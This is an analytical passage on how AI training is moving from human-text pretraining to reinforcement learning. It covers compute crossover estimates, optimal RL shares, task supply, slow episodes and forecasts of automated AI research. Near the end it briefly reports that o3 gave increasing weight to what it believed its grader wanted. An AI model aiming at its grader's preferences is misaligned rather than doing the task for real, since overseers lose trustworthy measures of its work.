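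Real base models don't average their sources so evenly, because they learn that novels, legal contracts and chatbot replies sound different and can imitate each in the right setting. Conversations with AI assistants might make up only 5% of a model's training text, but earlier AI systems would have written the assistant's part in nearly all of them. For the assistant's manner, *m* could then be close to 1 even though people wrote most of the training data. Marks and colleagues expect something like this, since information about each generation of chatbots helps to build the next generation's idea of an AI assistant.

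Model-written text also derives from human text, so increasing its share of the training data doesn't reduce the human knowledge in that data proportionally. Variety may be lost, though, because each generation of models passes on the answers and styles that its training favored. Developers can counteract this by filtering, as DeepSeek did, or by keeping plenty of older human writing in the training data. An agent that learned continually, as Sutton proposes, would have no new pretraining run to train it on human text again.

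## How fast the shift could come

A laboratory can move most of its training compute to reinforcement learning (RL) within about a year if it has the chips and the tasks. It may take longer for RL to become the source of most new capability, and that change can reverse when pretraining improves. Training without human data would require a method that nobody has shown to work outside games, so we can't extrapolate a growth rate to predict when it might happen.

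### When RL compute catches up

Suppose a developer's RL uses 1% as much compute as its pretraining. RL compute then grows tenfold every four months, and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. After t months, the ratio of RL to pretraining is

0.01 × 10^(t/4) / 4^(t/12).

RL catches up with pretraining after ten months, having grown about 320-fold while pretraining grew about threefold. If RL grew tenfold every three months, it would catch up after seven months, and if it grew tenfold every five months, after thirteen. Starting at 0.1% of pretraining instead of 1% would delay the date by five months, and starting at 10% would bring it forward by five.

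RL compute can't keep growing tenfold every four months once it has caught up with pretraining. At that point RL takes half of the training compute, so giving it the whole budget would only double it. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. If total compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes twenty months instead of four.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made a similar calculation in May 2025. OpenAI had said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which came out four months earlier, and Epoch took this to mean RL compute. If tenfold increases continued every three to five months, RL compute would probably catch up with that of the largest training runs by 2026, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

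The starting point was hard to estimate. Epoch used an estimate that the RL for DeepSeek-R1 had generated about 2 trillion tokens and taken 20% as much compute as pretraining. Both figures now look much too high. R1-Zero's run had 5.3 million episodes of about 12,000 tokens each, which comes to 64 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Unless R1's later RL stages were far longer than the R1-Zero run, RL took closer to 1% as much compute as pretraining. In the example above, correcting an error of that size delays the crossing by about seven months.

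### What developers have disclosed since

The forecast came true early for at least one company. Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale* that when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Cursor passed the same point with Composer 1.5 in February 2026.

Other developers were far below that level. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. It estimated that Google's figure was under 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch and higher for Gemini 3, though still small compared with other laboratories'. Google had some of the strongest models of that period, so a company could evidently build competitive models with relatively little RL. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their shares.

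Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to large AI companies, said that over half of the firm's training work involved RL, up from less than a quarter six months before. His figure covers one supplier's projects and does not measure compute, though *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported it as a shift in AI training generally.

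RL's share of training compute can also rise while the total falls. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. OpenAI's new methods got better results with less compute, but they probably weren't mature enough to run at GPT-4.5's scale. A company with spare chips may therefore not know how to use them for RL.

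All these figures are for finished models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Some of the remaining spending surely went to RL, but no outsider knows how much.

### How large a share RL should get

The best evidence on how developers *should* divide their compute comes from the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted one formula to the results:

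R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

Here R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of weights, T is its number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute used for RL. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The first term is the score the model would reach if C were equal to C₀, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. For example, if the first term is 50% and g is 8 percentage points, the model would score 42% with a tenth of the reference compute.

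Pretraining raises both terms. A lower loss went with a higher first term very consistently (rank correlation −0.99). More pretraining tokens also went with a higher g, but less consistently (correlation 0.84).

A simplified version shows why the best share for RL might change with the budget. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds h points and each tenfold increase in RL adds g points, whatever the budget. The best share for RL is then always

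g / (g + h).

With g at 8 and h at 24, RL should get 25% of the compute, whatever the total budget. If h falls to 16 because pretraining is running into diminishing returns, RL's share should rise to 33%. It would approach 100% only if more pretraining became almost worthless. Shen and colleagues found that extra pretraining became less valuable as budgets grew, so the best share for RL rose.

They then used the formula to compare hundreds of ways to divide each budget, for hypothetical models with up to 2 billion weights. The best share for RL rose from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million weights to 28% when it was 680 million.

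Extending this line gives only a rough idea of when half of the compute should go to RL, because the trend was seen over two orders of magnitude and has to be stretched across six more. The number of tokens grows roughly in step with model size along the line, so the larger model takes about 185 times as much compute. If every such increase added 8 points, RL's share would reach half after about six more tenfold increases, which would take the budget from roughly 10²⁰ operations to about 10²⁶. That is close to the training compute of recent leading models, but the match may well be a coincidence.

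Shen and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models. Their models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle had a single correct solution, and the largest model had a billion weights. The formula also describes only the steep part of a curve that must eventually level off, and it worked badly on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. The team repeated part of the study with a language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Lower loss again went with better results after RL, and training on more tokens went with faster improvement. This makes the general pattern more believable, but they tested only one model size and did not work out the best share for RL.

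### Whether more RL keeps paying

If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar gain, the yearly gains from RL will shrink once its compute catches up with pretraining and can no longer grow as fast. A developer whose RL compute grows tenfold every four months gets three such gains a year. If growth slows to fourfold a year, the same methods would yield only 0.6 of one, a fifth as much. Experience might therefore stop providing most of the new capability around the time it begins to use most of the compute.

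Ord makes the same point about money. By his illustrative figures, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining alone. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, he thought leading companies might get one more cheap increase.

His estimate that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in answering compute comes from OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about half the gain. He argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from models learning to make good use of longer reasoning, which requires more compute for every question. RL is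 even less efficient on long tasks, because a pass/fail reward has to cover more tokens.

A reader pointed out in a comment under *How Well Does RL Scale* that the low information in each reward isn't enough by itself to explain why RL's curve is flatter than pretraining's. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, its curve would start later but be just as steep. The slope would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on. It might, because tasks and answers usually get longer.

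Epoch AI called Ord's data thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain only a few points. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope in the o1 chart would shrink Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL while it was a small part of the total cost.

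Epoch is less worried about the cost of long reasoning, too. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, for roughly a third of the price. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though it acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. It agrees with Ord that new abilities tend to be expensive when they first appear.

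Epoch's criticism of the 10,000 figure is persuasive, but growth in RL compute is still limited. Better algorithms make each tenfold increase more valuable, but a company that already uses half of its compute for RL still has to pay for the next one. AI progress did not visibly slow in the year after Ord's essay, though pretraining also improved, so this is weak evidence about RL.

### The supply of tasks

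More RL also requires more tasks to practice on. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. At 64 attempts per task, one pass through them produces about 1.6 million episodes. A run of 10⁸ episodes would repeat the same tasks 63 times, and the model might memorize them. A developer can still use more compute on these tasks by letting the model work longer on each, but that raises RL's share of compute without adding variety to the model's training.

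New tasks are easiest to produce in software, where developers have largely automated the work. SWE-rebench, a public collection, began with 450,000 proposed changes to software projects. A language model wrote installation instructions for each project. The builders kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all such tests passed afterward, and nothing else broke. This check and earlier filters left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. Another project, SWE-smith, uses a model to put bugs into working software and keeps the bugs that break a test. SemiAnalysis believes some defunct startups have found buyers only because their private code can supply more tasks.

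Copying a website for agents to practice on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies. At that price, the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy 50,000. Since companies can reuse each copy to train later models, cost alone probably won't stop them from copying most common websites. Access to some of the real sites may be harder to get. Amazon has tried to keep OpenAI's shopping agent off its site, and Google has made it harder to collect data from products such as Gmail.

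Professional work is more expensive to turn into tasks because experts such as doctors, lawyers and accountants have to design the tasks, write example solutions and draw up grading rules. Patel estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He adds that a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

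How much this slows things down depends on how well RL generalizes. If practice at bookkeeping also makes a model better at planning hospital shifts, a few thousand good environments might cover most office work. If it doesn't, models will get better at each occupation only after somebody builds tasks for it. Rane told Kantrowitz there is proof of some generalization but it has "fundamental limitations." His company sells training data and environments, so he has an interest in that answer, but it is consistent with the mixed results of the transfer experiments.

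### Long episodes and slow experiments

A long episode takes time no matter how many chips a company owns, because the model writes tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take 2.8 hours. The company can run thousands of episodes in parallel, but in the standard method each update waits for them to finish. With episodes of a million tokens, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 3.3 years.

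Developers can shorten the wait by making fewer, larger updates. They can also change the weights while slow episodes are still running, which SemiAnalysis says can double the number of updates in the same time. The R1-Zero schedule would still take more than a year and a half. The talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) argues that such training depends on memory, learning signals and realistic environments as well as compute.

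A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked whether a model would need month-long episodes to learn month-long jobs. It probably wouldn't if the month consists mostly of reading and writing, which a model does much faster than a person, or if what it learns on shorter jobs carries over. But the school's supplies agent can't find out whether a supplier delivers on time in September until September. Because of delays like this, a lot of ordinary work doesn't meet Dwarkesh Patel's requirement that a model be able to grind at a task, with many attempts in a simulator.

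Silver and Sutton suggest that the time it takes to act in the physical world may be a "natural brake" on AI. In biology, for example, a single experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days, according to SemiAnalysis. If each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training had been a $500 experiment, together they would have cost $2.65 billion.

A rich company could pay that and buy enough robots. The laboratory robot in the earlier example needed about 300 years for that many attempts, so 300 robots would need about one year. But each batch would still take two days, because more robots don't make the cells grow faster, so the model would get results only about 180 times in the year. Adding robots would only increase the number of results it gets each time.

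Researchers can avoid part of this delay by running fewer physical experiments. Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to train an AI scientist, plans to try ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and take only the promising ones to its laboratory. In some fields, people have already done the experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures from a public database. Without good simulators or past results, as with a drug's effects over ten years, researchers have no obvious way around the delay.

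### Whether AI can remove these limits

AI itself might remove the limits that come from human labor. Models already build coding tasks and set up environments for their successors. If they could also write faithful copies of office software, judge professional work and design better RL algorithms, the amount of practice available to models might grow almost as fast as compute. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028.

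The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its mind several times about how soon this could happen. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

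The group changed its forecasts much more in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. These are serious forecasts, but within about twelve months the group has moved its dates both earlier and later by years.

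The forecasts also give no reason to expect more progress from experience than from human data. An automated researcher could find a better way to pretrain as easily as a better way to do RL. Jakub Pachocki says AI helped design OpenAI's most recent models, which are much better at predicting text than earlier ones.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical problem might prevent superintelligence by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said that models' weakest skills keep holding them back. A model may write far more code than a person without making its user a hundred times as productive. If AI makes 80% of a research project a hundred times faster and the other 20% no faster, the whole project goes about five times faster. To do much better, AI would have to speed up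 the remaining 20% too, which might include choosing what to study and waiting for experiments.

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said progress might also stall if AI became extremely good at everything people put into an environment but still did much worse outside it. He thinks this is unlikely, because RL already generalizes to some extent. If it did happen, nearly all training compute could go to experience while people still had to build a practice version of every new job.

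Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect society to change more slowly than the AI Futures Project does. They call AI a transformative technology and take the prospect of automated AI research seriously, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities will.

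That argument is about the effects of AI, but it also applies to training once agents need to learn outside simulators. An agent can't learn from the results of scheduling operations until a hospital lets it schedule them. The hospital may want a year of trials first, and its lawyers, insurers and unions may each ask for changes. Much faster AI research would do little to shorten this process. Both groups could therefore be right, because progress could be very fast on tasks that agents can learn entirely on a computer and much slower on tasks that need other people's permission.

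### How quickly human derivation could fade

Even if we knew exactly when the crossover in compute would happen, we would not know how long AI systems will remain human-derived. As long as developers keep pretraining on human text and adding more RL, the change would probably be gradual, and faster in some respects than in others.

Knowledge would change slowly. In the earlier example, rewards from 10⁸ episodes supplied at most 10⁸ bits, while human text supplied about 3 × 10¹³. If the number of episodes grew fourfold a year and the amount of text stayed the same, rewards would take about nine years to match the text. An agent that also learned from what it observed could do so much sooner. But language and goals can change within a single training run, as when R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese and o3 gave increasing weight to what it believed its grader wanted.

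A new method could make the change sudden. If a system that started from random weights outperformed pretrained models at general work and cost no more, companies could switch to it within one generation of models. Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, but the research behind it took far longer, and outsiders saw little of it until DeepMind published the result. A breakthrough at Ineffable Intelligence or Oak Lab could come with as little warning. Even then, a system that had to work with people would need some way to learn their language and conventions.

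Reliance on human text may also not decline at all while pretraining keeps improving, because each improvement gives developers another reason to start from it. OpenAI reportedly added increasing amounts of RL to one base model from o1 to GPT-5, but its pretraining then improved sharply in 2026. Unless most of that improvement came from text generated by other models, OpenAI's newest systems have probably taken more of their knowledge from people than o3 did, however much RL came afterward.
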